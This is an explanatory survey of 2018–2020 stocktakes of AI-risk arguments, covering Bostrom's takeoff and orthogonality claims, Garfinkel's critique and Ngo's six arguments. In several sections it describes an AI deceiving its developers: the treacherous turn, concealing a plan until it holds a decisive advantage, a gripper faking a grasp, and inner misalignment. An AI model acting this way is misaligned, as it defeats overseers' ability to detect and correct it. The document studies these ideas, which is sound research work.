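# Stocktakes of the shift in arguments for AI risk around 2019

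## The classic argument and the claims inside it

Some researchers worry that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of the future to them. For years the published case for this worry came mostly from two writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, set it out in essays. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made it at book length in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). In their version, the classic argument, one AI system jumps far ahead of everything else, has the wrong goal and takes control.

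Between late 2018 and 2020, several people who took AI risk seriously re-examined the arguments for it and reported that these had changed. Their colleagues now gave several arguments instead of one, and some of the new ones had little to do with the old. Their posts, talks and reviews are stocktakes, meaning that each lists or compares the arguments in use at the time or reports how those arguments had shifted. Whether the shift should make anyone less worried is harder to judge, and depends on which parts of the classic argument its conclusion relied on.

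### From human level to takeover

The argument starts from the premise that human intelligence is far below the highest possible level. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) call it "a small basecamp on a vast mountain side". Computers already far outperform people at arithmetic and chess, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom see reason to expect the same in general reasoning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. This doesn't require consciousness, since a machine with no inner life could still be better than people at steering the world toward its goals.

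The next claim is that the handover from human to machine control might be sudden, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom give two reasons for it. The first is computing overhang. If hardware keeps getting cheaper before anyone finds the algorithms for general intelligence, whoever finds them can immediately run many copies on an enormous stock of cheap machines, each far faster than a human mind. The second is recursive self-improvement. An AI as skilled as its makers at designing AI can improve its own design or build a better successor, and each version is better at making the next. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway growth that might follow, and *The Problem*, a later restatement of the classic case, uses it too.

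Bostrom puts the idea into a formula in his fourth chapter. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, one of her weekly posts for an online reading group on the book, summarises it. In symbols:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ (optimization power) is the effort going into improving it, and $R$ (recalcitrance) is how much effort a given gain in intelligence takes. Bostrom expects $O$ to rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and researchers. He expects it to rise faster still after "crossover", when the system itself does most of the work of improving it. He expects $R$ to fall, since a system that reads quickly could absorb the internet and a project could buy more hardware. He calls the takeoff from human level to superintelligence fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if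 it takes decades or centuries. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but doesn't rule out a slow one.

Crossover is further off than it sounds. Grace imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster. If staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, and the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible. To get near crossover, Google's products would have to do most of what its employees depend on.

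The first system to come through takeoff might have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. It could then form a "singleton", a world order with only one effective agency at the top. According to a blog summary of Bostrom's fifth chapter, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 5* (2020), reaching strong superintelligence some months before the next machine could be enough. A system with such an advantage might not use it, just as the United States did not conquer the world when it had the only atomic bombs in 1945. Bostrom's answer, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports it, is that many of the things that hold people back don't apply to artificial systems. For example, a machine might not share people's wariness of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling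 it.

None of this would be alarming if the system shared people's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources. A machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, would have a use for the resources people live on and would correctly identify people as an obstacle to taking them. It is hard to write all human values into a machine, so the goal its designers specify will probably leave most of those values out. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system try to do what its designers intend.

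In the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom uses a story to explain why we might fail to catch and fix the mistake during testing. Over some decades, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, and each time smarter software reduces the accidents. Everyone learns that smarter means safer. Then a research group tests a general AI in a sandbox (a sealed environment), finds that it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more intelligent, and lets it out. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn, in which the AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough.

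An AI can make the treacherous turn without having planned it long in advance. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, and it gets better at both each year. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can stop it, and if it doesn't, it can keep the idea to itself until it does.

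Muehlhauser and Bostrom doubt that confining the AI would be enough, because confinement pits human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. Even if it worked, they say, it might only delay the problem, since other teams are "probably not far behind" and may be less careful. This is slightly at odds with the picture of one system far ahead of all others. The two are consistent only if a short lead in time can be a huge lead in capability, and much of the later argument was about whether it can.

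### Fast, discontinuous, concentrated

People who summarise the classic argument often say only that AI "takes off". The phrase covers three claims, and a person can hold any of them without the others. The first is that progress will be fast, so getting from human level to superintelligence will take little calendar time. The second is that progress will be discontinuous, with capability jumping well above the earlier trend. The third is that progress will be concentrated, so one system or one project will end up with the power.

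Two people who agree on how long the transition will take can still appear to disagree, because writers use the terms for takeoff speed differently. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. The LessWrong wiki's entry *AI Takeoff* applies "soft" to a takeoff of years or decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who wrote about takeoff for the forecasting group AI Impacts, uses "soft takeoff" in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* to mean something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the pace. If the original took about a century, that is one to ten years, which Bostrom would mostly have called "moderate".

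Bostrom's own formula shows why self-improvement need not cause a jump. Suppose a system past crossover supplies all of its own optimization power $O$ in proportion to its intelligence $I$, so that $O = cI$.

- If recalcitrance stays constant, $dI/dt = (c/R)\,I$. Growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
- If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence ($R = rI$), the two cancel and $dI/dt = c/r$. Intelligence climbs in a straight line.
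- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence grows ($R = r/I$), then $dI/dt = (c/r)\,I^2$, and the curve runs to infinity in finite time.

All three are cases of recursive self-improvement, but only the last is an explosion in the strict sense, and even there the curve is smooth throughout. Whether an observer would call it a discontinuity depends on the trend before crossover. Someone who had extrapolated from decades of slow progress could be badly surprised by a smooth exponential.

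A jump can also come without the loop. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, remarked in a later written exchange with Yudkowsky that a discontinuity could come from recursive feedback, but also from turning up the parameters of a machine learning experiment. And the loop can run without any single system improving itself. In the model known as Comprehensive AI Services, many specialised systems each do one kind of task, and some of them do AI research that improves the others.

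Concentration depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up, and fast growth can make that gap large even without a discontinuity. If two projects grow along the same exponential curve, with the leader ahead by a time $L$ and capability doubling every $d$, the leader is $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as the runner-up. With a six-month lead, the ratio is about 1.4 if capability doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month.

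The obvious objection is that the leading project's lead would shrink as progress sped up. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases people who hold this view: discontinuous jumps in technology are very rare, one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined, and trade and theft will spread the leader's discoveries, so its rivals will stay only slightly behind and can form coalitions against it. Kokotajlo argued that a soft takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Within months he concluded that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he recommended leaving the post out of a community review of the year's best work, though he also offered an improved version. The disagreement depends mainly on whether secrets leak faster when progress is faster, which is an empirical question that can't be settled by showing that progress is smooth.

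Rohin Shah, who ran a newsletter on alignment research, took much the same view of the logic in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in 2020. He wrote that continuity is relevant to whether recursive self-improvement happens and whether some actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, but does not completely determine either. He thought the main thing at stake was whether people would have time to react and fix problems as they came up. This bears directly on the last step of the classic argument, where correction comes too late. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) is devoted to how Bostrom's conclusions depend on discontinuity.

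### What had changed by 2018

Since Bostrom's book, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had become the main method in AI. Ben Garfinkel pointed out in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) that most of the writing on AI catastrophe was older than its rise. The change matters for the argument that AI capabilities could jump suddenly, because a computing overhang requires that the hardware already exists and only an idea is missing. Shah wrote that much of the recent progress had come from using more computing power, which suggests a smoother path, because developers use up the hardware as they go. He also noted that anyone who thinks current methods lack an essential ability, such as causal reasoning, can reply that no amount of computing power will supply it. In that case, the missing idea could still arrive all at once and cause a jump.

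The other development was criticism from within the field. Grace had doubted the case for a fast takeoff from the start. In her 2014 post she reconstructed Bostrom's argument in ten steps, supplying some of the assumptions herself, and said she didn't think it held. She considered the most controversial step to be the claim that either growth before crossover would already be explosive or crossover was close. She also looked for evidence that a rush of interest speeds up a technology's progress. Her one example was renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply in the early 1980s, and she found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and the measures of progress. She more or less acknowledged that a single example is weak evidence.

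A commenter on the same post questioned the overhang, asking why a machine that can read at enormous speed would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Later developments supported the objection, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before anyone claimed human-level generality for them.

By 2018 Grace and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, had both published doubts about sudden jumps, and Garfinkel sent his audience to their writing. Neither had stopped worrying about alignment. They had stopped relying on the jump, which left open how much of Bostrom's argument could stand without it. The stocktakes came over the next two years:

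- 2018: Garfinkel's talk in London, a critical review of the published case.
- January 2019: Richard Ngo's list of separate arguments for working on AI safety.
- March 2019: Wei Dai's list of sources of AI risk.
- May 2019: Adamczewski's analysis of what *Superintelligence* assumes.
- 2019–2020: the AI Impacts interviews with researchers who expected AI to go well by default.
- January 2020: Shah's review of two years of alignment work.
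- July 2020: a long interview with Garfinkel about the classic argument.

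## A critical review of the published case: Garfinkel in 2018 and 2020

Ben Garfinkel gave the first of the stocktakes in a London talk to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Quite a few of them had moved into AI or were thinking about it, and Garfinkel said it was a good time to ask whether the reasons that first drew them to AI still held. He worked on AI governance and told them to be somewhat skeptical of his more technical points.

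Garfinkel came back to the subject in July 2020 in a long interview for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists (*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). A few days later he answered readers' questions online in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He mentioned there that he had recorded the interview about a year earlier, so it mostly reflects what he thought in mid-2019.

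### Importance and leverage

The simplest argument for working on AI is that AI is a big deal. It has three premises: what matters most is our effect on future generations, technology will make their world very different from ours, and AI will probably change it more than most technologies. Garfinkel found all three plausible but denied that they show working on AI is a good way to influence the long-run future.

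Garfinkel's example is an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for people alive today. The Industrial Revolution mattered enormously, but it's hard to name anything this man could have done about it that would have had a lasting and foreseeable effect. He lacks leverage, which in Garfinkel's sense requires an outcome that could go either way and will then foreseeably stay good or bad far into the future. In the interview, Garfinkel suggested that the man could perhaps have spread the new technology faster or backed a better country to lead. But England's dominance had largely faded two centuries later anyway.

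The first farmers were even worse off because, as Garfinkel explained online, early societies competed with no authority to enforce agreements between them. If farming gave a group an edge, some group was bound to adopt it, and the others had to follow or be subjugated, even if they preferred hunting and gathering.

Commenters on the forum version of Garfinkel's talk made two replies. The first was that an AI accident, unlike a steam engine accident, might kill everyone, and that safety research could make this less likely. Preventing extinction certainly has a lasting effect, but this reply assumes that such an accident is a serious possibility, so it can't defend the "big deal" argument on its own. The second was that a wheel has to be round, whereas people could build powerful AI in many different ways, and the difficulty of switching might keep an early choice in place. That is a better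 answer to the Englishman, though it would need an example of a design choice that mattered for centuries.

Garfinkel thought that people might eventually hand so much control to machines that they couldn't take it back. But he doubted that anyone today could do much about how the handover goes if it takes a thousand years. A reader later asked him whether the comparison with industry gets worse the faster AI takes off, and he agreed. If one system suddenly became more powerful than the rest of the world, whoever had shaped it would have enormous leverage. So someone who stops expecting such a jump has less reason to fear AI, and also less reason to think that work done now will make a difference.

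### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Garfinkel then considered three more specific reasons to work on AI, and thought each had a gap.

The argument from instability is that AI could make a great-power war more likely. Countries will compete for its military and economic benefits, the balance of power may shift, and governments may misjudge weapons they don't yet understand. Garfinkel gave Lempel and colleagues a concrete example. Nuclear powers deter each other because each can strike back after an attack, but autonomous underwater drones might make it easier to track the submarines that carry the retaliatory missiles.

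He considered this plausible but badly under-researched, so nobody knew how worried to be. For someone who cares mainly about the far future, a war matters mainly if it is terrible enough to do permanent damage, which a mid-sized war by historical standards might not do. He admitted that this was a callous way to look at it. In the interview he added that even someone devoted to preventing war might do better to work on hypersonic missiles or US-China relations.

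Lock-in happens when a decision or outcome permanently fixes part of the long-term future. The American constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have had effects for generations, and decisions about how to design or govern AI might last longer. Garfinkel replied that very little in history has lasted for thousands of years, apart from some major religions. Ancient Egypt was a dominant power for millennia and has little influence now. He also argued that people have rarely been able to tell in advance what would be worth locking in.

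The historical record may be a poor guide here, because institutions have always depended on people, who die or change their minds. Garfinkel acknowledged in the interview that values written into software that runs an economy could be much harder to change than a constitution, but he doubted that anyone would make such an irreversible decision soon. The gap in this case is therefore mostly about timing.

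The case from accidents starts from a problem engineers already have, which is that it is difficult to build an AI system that behaves as intended in all circumstances. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and others, had described the difficulties in terms that machine learning researchers recognised. As systems become more powerful and people give them more responsibility, failures should become more serious. But a cleaning robot breaking a vase is far less serious than the end of civilisation, and when Garfinkel looked for writing that explained how accidents could become that severe, he found mainly *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays.

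### Objections to the accident case

Garfinkel thought a handful of texts was a small basis for a career change, and he was just as bothered by how little serious criticism they had received. Many AI researchers who heard a summary of the argument found it implausible but didn't write down why. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a response by someone who did worry about AI risk, agreed that the arguments had no good critics, because experts such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought they were too obviously wrong to be worth the time.

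Wei Dai, who had written about AI risk on the forum LessWrong for years, objected in 2020 that people there had already noticed many of the problems. Garfinkel accepted this and named Katja Grace and the economist Robin Hanson as earlier critics. But it made him more uneasy, because it meant good criticisms had been available and few people had taken them up.

Garfinkel's complaint that most of the writing came before deep learning is only partly fair to Bostrom. Garfinkel said in 2020 that machine learning had already largely overtaken older approaches to AI when *Superintelligence* came out. He recalled that Bostrom's chapter on giving an AI goals spends only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. So Bostrom could have discussed the methods people now use and mostly didn't. This doesn't make his argument wrong, because he meant it to apply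 to any sufficiently capable system, but somebody still had to show that it applies to systems trained with these methods.

Garfinkel had the same objection to the abstract concepts and toy examples. In the best-known example, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, and it turns all the world's resources into paperclips. Defenders answer that the story was meant to illustrate that a very capable system could have a goal nobody wants, not to forecast what will happen. Garfinkel agreed that such a system is possible in principle, but he couldn't find the realistic case the story was supposed to represent. If developers train a system on how people respond to requests, or reward it when they like what it did, it should learn to interpret requests with common sense.

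A related objection is to the claim that human values are too complicated to write down. Developers can't write down how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter either, but machines have learned to do both. This weakens the idea that an AI would destroy the world through a misunderstanding. It doesn't rule out an AI that understands people but has different goals, such as Bostrom's AI with the electrodes, and one reader of the 2018 talk pointed out that the argument for AI risk needs only that kind of AI.

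Garfinkel's most developed objection is about the order of events. In the classic stories, a system first becomes generally capable, and then somebody gives it a goal. In machine learning, feedback shapes a system's abilities and its goals at the same time. He asked Lempel to imagine training a robot to clean houses by rewarding it for reducing dust. It would soon rip open cushions to get at the dust inside, and its developers would see that the reward was wrong long before the robot could threaten anyone. They couldn't sell it until they found a better way to convey what they wanted, so slow progress on alignment would delay useful robots. He concluded that there is less of a deadline for solving alignment than Yudkowsky and Bostrom suggest, because capability can't get far ahead of it.

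A commenter on the talk thought Garfinkel had misread the classics, because an AI that improves itself is already pursuing something and so must have a goal before it becomes superintelligent. The commenter also doubted that the order mattered, since an accident is possible either way. Another reader thought it did matter, because a system that is already capable could work out what its designers meant.

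Later practice doesn't fully support either side. In 2020 a reader suggested that GPT-3, a large language model, looked more like a case of capability coming first and goals later. Garfinkel answered that training had given it both a goal, to produce text that would be unsurprising on the internet, and the skill to achieve it. Four years after the exchange about order, someone mentioned Constitutional AI in that thread. In this method, Anthropic has a chatbot rewrite its answers to be more ethical and then trains it to answer more like the rewritten versions. The chatbot therefore has much of its capability before it has the goal its developers care about. That order is closer to the one in the classic stories than Garfinkel expected, but the method also supports his optimism, because it relies on the chatbot already having some grasp of what "ethical" means.

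The reader who raised GPT-3 also made a more worrying point. If goals and capabilities come out of the same process, developers might know exactly which goal they want and have no way to produce it. Garfinkel answered that no sane person would then deploy the system. That left deployment by states that wanted a doomsday weapon or groups that wanted to destroy the world, and he thought both unlikely. His answer only works if the developers can tell that the goal is wrong. Garfinkel had conceded to Lempel that there might be an "unhappy valley", in which alignment techniques are good enough to make an AI city planner look sensible but not good enough to make it safe, and developers would find a bad city plan much harder to spot than a torn cushion.

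### What his testimony can show

Garfinkel had used the term "justification drift" for the community keeping its interest in AI while its reasons changed, and had treated it as a warning sign. Asked after the talk whether he had seen this happen, he said he had, including in himself. He had started out especially concerned about accidents and now put relatively more weight on instability. He had also spoken to technical researchers who used to be especially concerned about an intelligence explosion. A number of the people he spoke to still feared a catastrophic accident, but their concern no longer relied on a single system making a massive jump.

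This is good evidence that such people existed, and he is a good witness to his own change of mind, but it is very little evidence of how common the change was. He gave no names or numbers, and people who doubt a jump may be more likely to talk to someone who doubts it too. In 2020 he said again that the safety researchers he spoke to mostly pictured the risk differently from *Superintelligence*, and noted that they weren't a random sample.

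One of his readers, who had been talking to researchers in the field since 2016, remembered it differently. This person had already heard many people say in the summer of 2017 that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model, and thought that few people had changed their minds since. In the reader's view, the field had gained younger people who tended to agree with Paul Christiano, and Christiano may just have been publishing views he had always held. Rohin Shah replied that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He also corrected the reader's claim that the new views came from people arriving from machine learning. Shah, Christiano and Adam Gleave had all come from other areas of computer science and had moved to machine learning because they thought it the more promising approach to safety.

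The share of researchers who rely on an argument can fall because people change their minds or because the field's membership changes. If 80 of 100 researchers rely on the jump and 100 newcomers arrive who don't, the share falls from 80% to 40% without anyone reconsidering anything. Telling the two explanations apart would have required asking the same people at two different times, and Garfinkel's conversations weren't a survey of that kind.

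### The brain in a box

In the interview, Garfinkel explained why he doubted sudden jumps. He borrowed Yudkowsky's phrase "brain in a box" for the scenario where AI stays narrow and fairly unimportant until, over perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system with roughly the abilities of a human mind. Most discussion of the intelligence explosion is about what happens after that point. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) called the two steps "sudden emergence" and an "explosive aftermath" and pointed out that people tended to assume they came together. As far as he could remember, Bostrom's book had no argument for sudden emergence.

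He thought it more likely that AI would take over more tasks each year while individual systems gradually became more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already be far better than people at most things, and many other powerful systems would exist. He also thought very general systems might never matter much, a possibility he took from his colleague Eric Drexler, who argued that specialised systems often do better, as specialised workers do in a large economy.

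Smooth progress would let people see what was coming and meet small versions of a safety problem before large ones. They could learn by trial and error, and use earlier AI systems to check later ones. He didn't claim that this would be enough, and noted that people have long seen climate change coming and still not dealt with it properly.

Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. He treated the speed of change as a separate question. He gave at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. He put the chance that the shift to the faster pace would take two years or less, if it happened, below 5%.

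The evidence about jumps comes mostly from other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concluded that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare, and that the arguments for treating human-level AI as an exception were uncompelling, "but not decisively so". A commenter on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* looked at 50 technologies and found that big discontinuities were much more common than the 5% that people in the discussion kept citing. The sample was informal, and the commenter later marked one example, the printing press, as probably wrong. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the number of jumps someone finds depends on what they measure and how large a change they count as a jump. Together, the findings make a figure like 10% reasonable and one like 1% hard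 to defend.

Defenders of a jump also point to evolution. Humans have been to the moon, yet few generations separate them from ancestors who could make only crude tools. Garfinkel took this argument seriously but gave it little weight, because he hadn't found more than a page of writing that worked out the comparison. Some people told him he was too hard on arguments just because nobody had written them up. The complaint is fair, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on its length, but an argument that exists only in conversation is difficult to check.

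A reader asked whether a lead of a few months might still let one project pull ahead, and Garfinkel said he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen. He also didn't expect several misaligned systems to protect people by keeping each other in check, any more than gorillas can count on wars between humans to protect them.

### Hidden goals

Bostrom claimed that almost any possible goal gives an AI reason to seek power. Garfinkel said that this is a poor way to predict what engineers will build. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one window open, yet planes don't fly like that, because their builders select for closed windows. The comparison works if developers can see an AI's goals as easily as they can see a window. A reader added that an AI willing to seize power is more effective than one that isn't, so competition might select for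 that willingness.

In the treacherous turn scenario, developers can't see the AI system's goal. Garfinkel answered that a world full of AI systems should produce clumsy deceptions before it produces a perfect one. He gave the example of a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Lempel asked whether systems might start lying only once they could get away with it. Garfinkel replied that even if they got away with it 90% of the time, people would catch some of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that fifty in a row go unnoticed is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. But a system that waits until it is sure of success makes no failed attempts for people to catch. Garfinkel acknowledged that all of these considerations become weaker as progress becomes more discontinuous, so his answer to the treacherous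 turn depends on his case against a sudden jump in progress.

He was least sure about what is now usually called inner misalignment, in which training produces a system whose goal differs from the one it was trained on. Researchers, several of them at MIRI, had just described a version of this and called it "mesa-optimization". They compared it to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use birth control. Garfinkel suspected that longer and more varied training might remove the difference between the goals, and that people would notice the problem early if it was real. He also said several times that he didn't properly understand the argument. His review is therefore much stronger on the case from 2014 than on the one that was replacing it.

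### What he still supported

Garfinkel compared his position to finding a doubtful assumption and a missing step in a published proof. The theorem may still be true, and the proof may be repairable, but nobody should treat the theorem as settled. He disagreed with the arguments that people had worked out in detail, while those he found more promising often appeared only in a couple of blog posts. For example, Christiano had described a gradual way of losing control to AI, and Hanson replied that economists' work on hired agents gives no reason to think that a smarter agent is worse for the person who hires it. Christiano answered, but the discussion went little further. Garfinkel said that people would be alarmed if the case for worrying about climate change were in this state.

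Garfinkel's own criticism had a similar weakness, since he had presented most of it in a talk, an interview and a set of slides. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objected that an interview is harder to analyze closely than an article, but its own response was mainly 80 minutes of video.

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he now thought an existential accident was roughly ten times less likely than he once had. In the online discussion he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%, which was lower than most of his colleagues would have said. He still thought this was more than high enough to justify a lot of work. His remaining concern about accidents rested on the general argument that AI systems have safety problems today, and that these may grow as the systems become more powerful. He said his view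 wouldn't change much even if nothing in *Superintelligence* held up.

Garfinkel still wanted the field to grow, and he thought machine learning researchers who cared about the long term should consider joining it. He wouldn't tell a biologist drawn to preventing pandemics to switch to AI. He thought one could say with some confidence that the risk from nuclear war or pandemics isn't tiny, but he couldn't say that about AI. But very few people were working on AI risk, fewer than a hundred by his count in 2018. In a remark recorded after the interview, he added that he believed making and marketing the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more than everyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research.

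## Lists and classifications: Ngo, Dai and Kokotajlo, Shah

In January 2019 Richard Ngo, who described himself as a newcomer to the field, had just been to a conference on beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind). He was surprised by how varied the attendees' reasons for caring about AI safety were. He had come across several lines of thought before but had taken them for facets of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) counted at least six arguments and claimed that a person could believe any one of them without believing any of the others.

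The six arguments are Ngo's own interpretation of what people believed, and he didn't necessarily endorse any of them. He didn't say how many attendees gave each one, so his post is good evidence of the range of arguments in circulation in early 2019, but not of how popular each one was.

### Six arguments

Ngo begins with the argument that maximisers are dangerous. It adds a premise to the start of the classic argument, that a superintelligent AI will act as if it maximises expected utility because doing anything else is provably irrational. The classic premises follow, which are that people can't write down a utility function that describes human values precisely, that an AI that optimises very hard for any other function will seize control, and that it will improve too quickly for anyone to correct it.

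An agent maximises expected utility if it has a function $U$ that scores outcomes and it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$. The usual reason to expect this of a superintelligence is that other agents could exploit it if it behaved differently. Suppose a machine prefers a mine to a forest, a forest to a harbour and a harbour to a mine, and will pay a little for each swap. A trader can lead it round the circle until it has the mine it started with and less money.

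Ngo noted that Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah had both disputed this premise. In his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah wrote that AI systems need not have utility functions, except in a vacuous sense. For example, a broken robot that twitches forever maximises a function that gives a score of 1 to exactly that sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. So the mathematics doesn't show that a system will pursue a goal in the world. Shah thought the support for that assumption came instead from intuitions and conceptual arguments, which he still considered quite strong. Hanson and Christiano rejected the sudden jump in the last premise.

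If somebody wrote down the right utility function, developers would still have to build an AI that tries to maximise it, and Ngo says nobody knows how to do this even in theory. He calls this the target loading problem. Developers can give a neural network only a finite number of examples and rewards, and the network may extrapolate from them in ways a human wouldn't. This is close to inner misalignment, but Ngo stated it more generally so that he didn't have to define an "optimiser". That was sensible, because the term is hard to define. Shah points out in his review that if an optimiser is anything that makes some quantity go up, a bottle cap is an optimiser for keeping water in the bottle.

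The prosaic alignment problem, which Ngo took from a post by Paul Christiano, starts from the premise that people may build prosaic AGI, human-level AI that doesn't depend on any new understanding of intelligence. The argument doesn't require a jump or a single dominant system. In this scenario, such AIs soon become the main economic actors. They run the most important corporations, earn most of the money and have enough political influence that people can't agree to limit their use. A company or country that slows down to align its AIs more closely with its values loses to competitors that don't. Eventually the AIs' decisions become too complicated for people to understand or give feedback on, so people can no longer correct the differences between the AIs' values and their own. Most of the resources of the far future then belong to AIs that don't prioritise human values. Ngo added that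 having many AIs and many people makes alignment harder, because AIs that each serve their own human perfectly can still fight each other.

Ngo credited Wei Dai with drawing attention to the human safety problem, which concerns the people an AI obeys. The premise is that no human is safe, meaning that none would produce a good future in the long run if given absolute power. If so, it isn't enough to build an AI that faithfully carries out the values of even a very altruistic person. One reason no human is safe is that power corrupts. Ngo thought a subtler reason was that people behave like rational agents with stable values only in ordinary circumstances. Addictive stimuli and strange moral predicaments show that their values are somewhat incoherent. Ngo expected that if his brain ran for a billion years, his values would shift in ways he wouldn't now endorse.

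Ngo doubted that handing power to a group would help much. A committee is less erratic than one person, but as it grows it develops the familiar problems of democracy, and he didn't expect democracy to keep working for millennia. A reader suggested storing a copy of a trusted person's mind and starting again from that copy every 30 days. This would stop the person's values from drifting, but they would still face situations that nothing had prepared them for. The reader admitted that even the wisest people would probably choose badly in some of those.

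Ngo's category of misuse and vulnerabilities covers catastrophes that could happen even if AI always does its best to carry out our intentions. AI that is superhuman at research could invent destructive weapons faster than people learn to coordinate over them. Leaders could use automated surveillance and enforcement to make a totalitarian government permanent. People might entrust AI with a huge project, such as engineering the climate, without checking it properly, and a bug could be disastrous. Attackers could hack the AIs that run critical infrastructure.

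Ngo's most general argument is that AI will have a large impact. The weaker of its two versions, the "big deal" argument, is that AGI will be at least as big an economic change as the Industrial Revolution. Ngo accepted Garfinkel's point that this argument also requires leverage, meaning that people can influence how the change turns out. He guessed that people would have more influence than they did during the Industrial Revolution, because AI would develop faster than industry did and power would therefore be more concentrated during the transition.

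The strong version is that AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Humans largely control the world because of their intelligence, so we should expect much more intelligent entities to control our future unless we have a reliable and feasible way to prevent it, and nobody has found one. Ngo later named this the second species argument.

### Whether the six are separate

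Ngo's claim that the six arguments are separate holds only if someone could consistently accept any one of them and reject the other five. His readers tested this claim on two pairs of arguments.

One reader couldn't see the difference between the target loading problem and the prosaic alignment problem. The reader wrote that we would have no prosaic alignment problem if we knew how to make an agent that tries to do what we want, and suggested that the prosaic problem was just a concrete story about how failing at target loading could lead to catastrophe. Ngo replied that the prosaic problem could also come from outer misalignment, where developers train the AI on the wrong goal to begin with. For example, a company could succeed perfectly in giving its AI the goal of raising quarterly profit. But he agreed that the two were different types of thing, since target loading is a technical difficulty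 and the prosaic problem is a course of events. He eventually concluded that the post didn't separate the arguments satisfactorily and added a note saying so.

The prosaic problem depends on target loading in another way. Aligning an AI puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage only if it takes time or money. If developers could give an AI exactly the right goal without either, much of Christiano's scenario would disappear.

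Dai thought that human safety and misuse were aspects of one problem, namely that humans aren't safe agents. His example was people carelessly using a technology that destroys us. If an AI did this while pursuing a harmless goal, everyone would call it a failure of AI safety, so he thought we should call it a failure of human safety when people do it. Another reader answered that misuse involves people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, while the human safety problem is that perhaps everybody would turn out to be careless or malevolent, given enough power and a weird enough situation.

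Ngo agreed and gave an example in which human safety is a problem but misuse isn't. In it, a few wise and benevolent people run the whole world with an AGI that carries out their practical commands but can't help them with ethics. The danger of misuse is gone, but nobody knows whether their values will stay good for a million years. Misuse can also be a problem when human safety isn't, if people's values would hold up in the long run but somebody builds a terrible weapon first. Dai accepted the distinction and objected only to the names.

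The large impacts argument is a more serious difficulty for Ngo's claim that you can believe any one of the six arguments without the others. Someone can believe that AI will have a huge impact without accepting any of the more specific arguments, but anyone who believes that a maximiser will seize control of the world must also believe that AI will have a large impact. So the claim is false if taken literally.

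Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, saw the relationship in much the same way within days of Ngo's post. He thought the overarching problem was that AI will have large impacts and nobody has a strong account of why those impacts must be good. The effects of new technology are very hard to predict, so different people will turn this broad worry into different scenarios. Shah thought this mostly explained why there were so many arguments. Apart from the overarching one, he found all of them fairly compelling. He was most worried by target loading and by the maximiser argument, restated to be about goal-directed systems.

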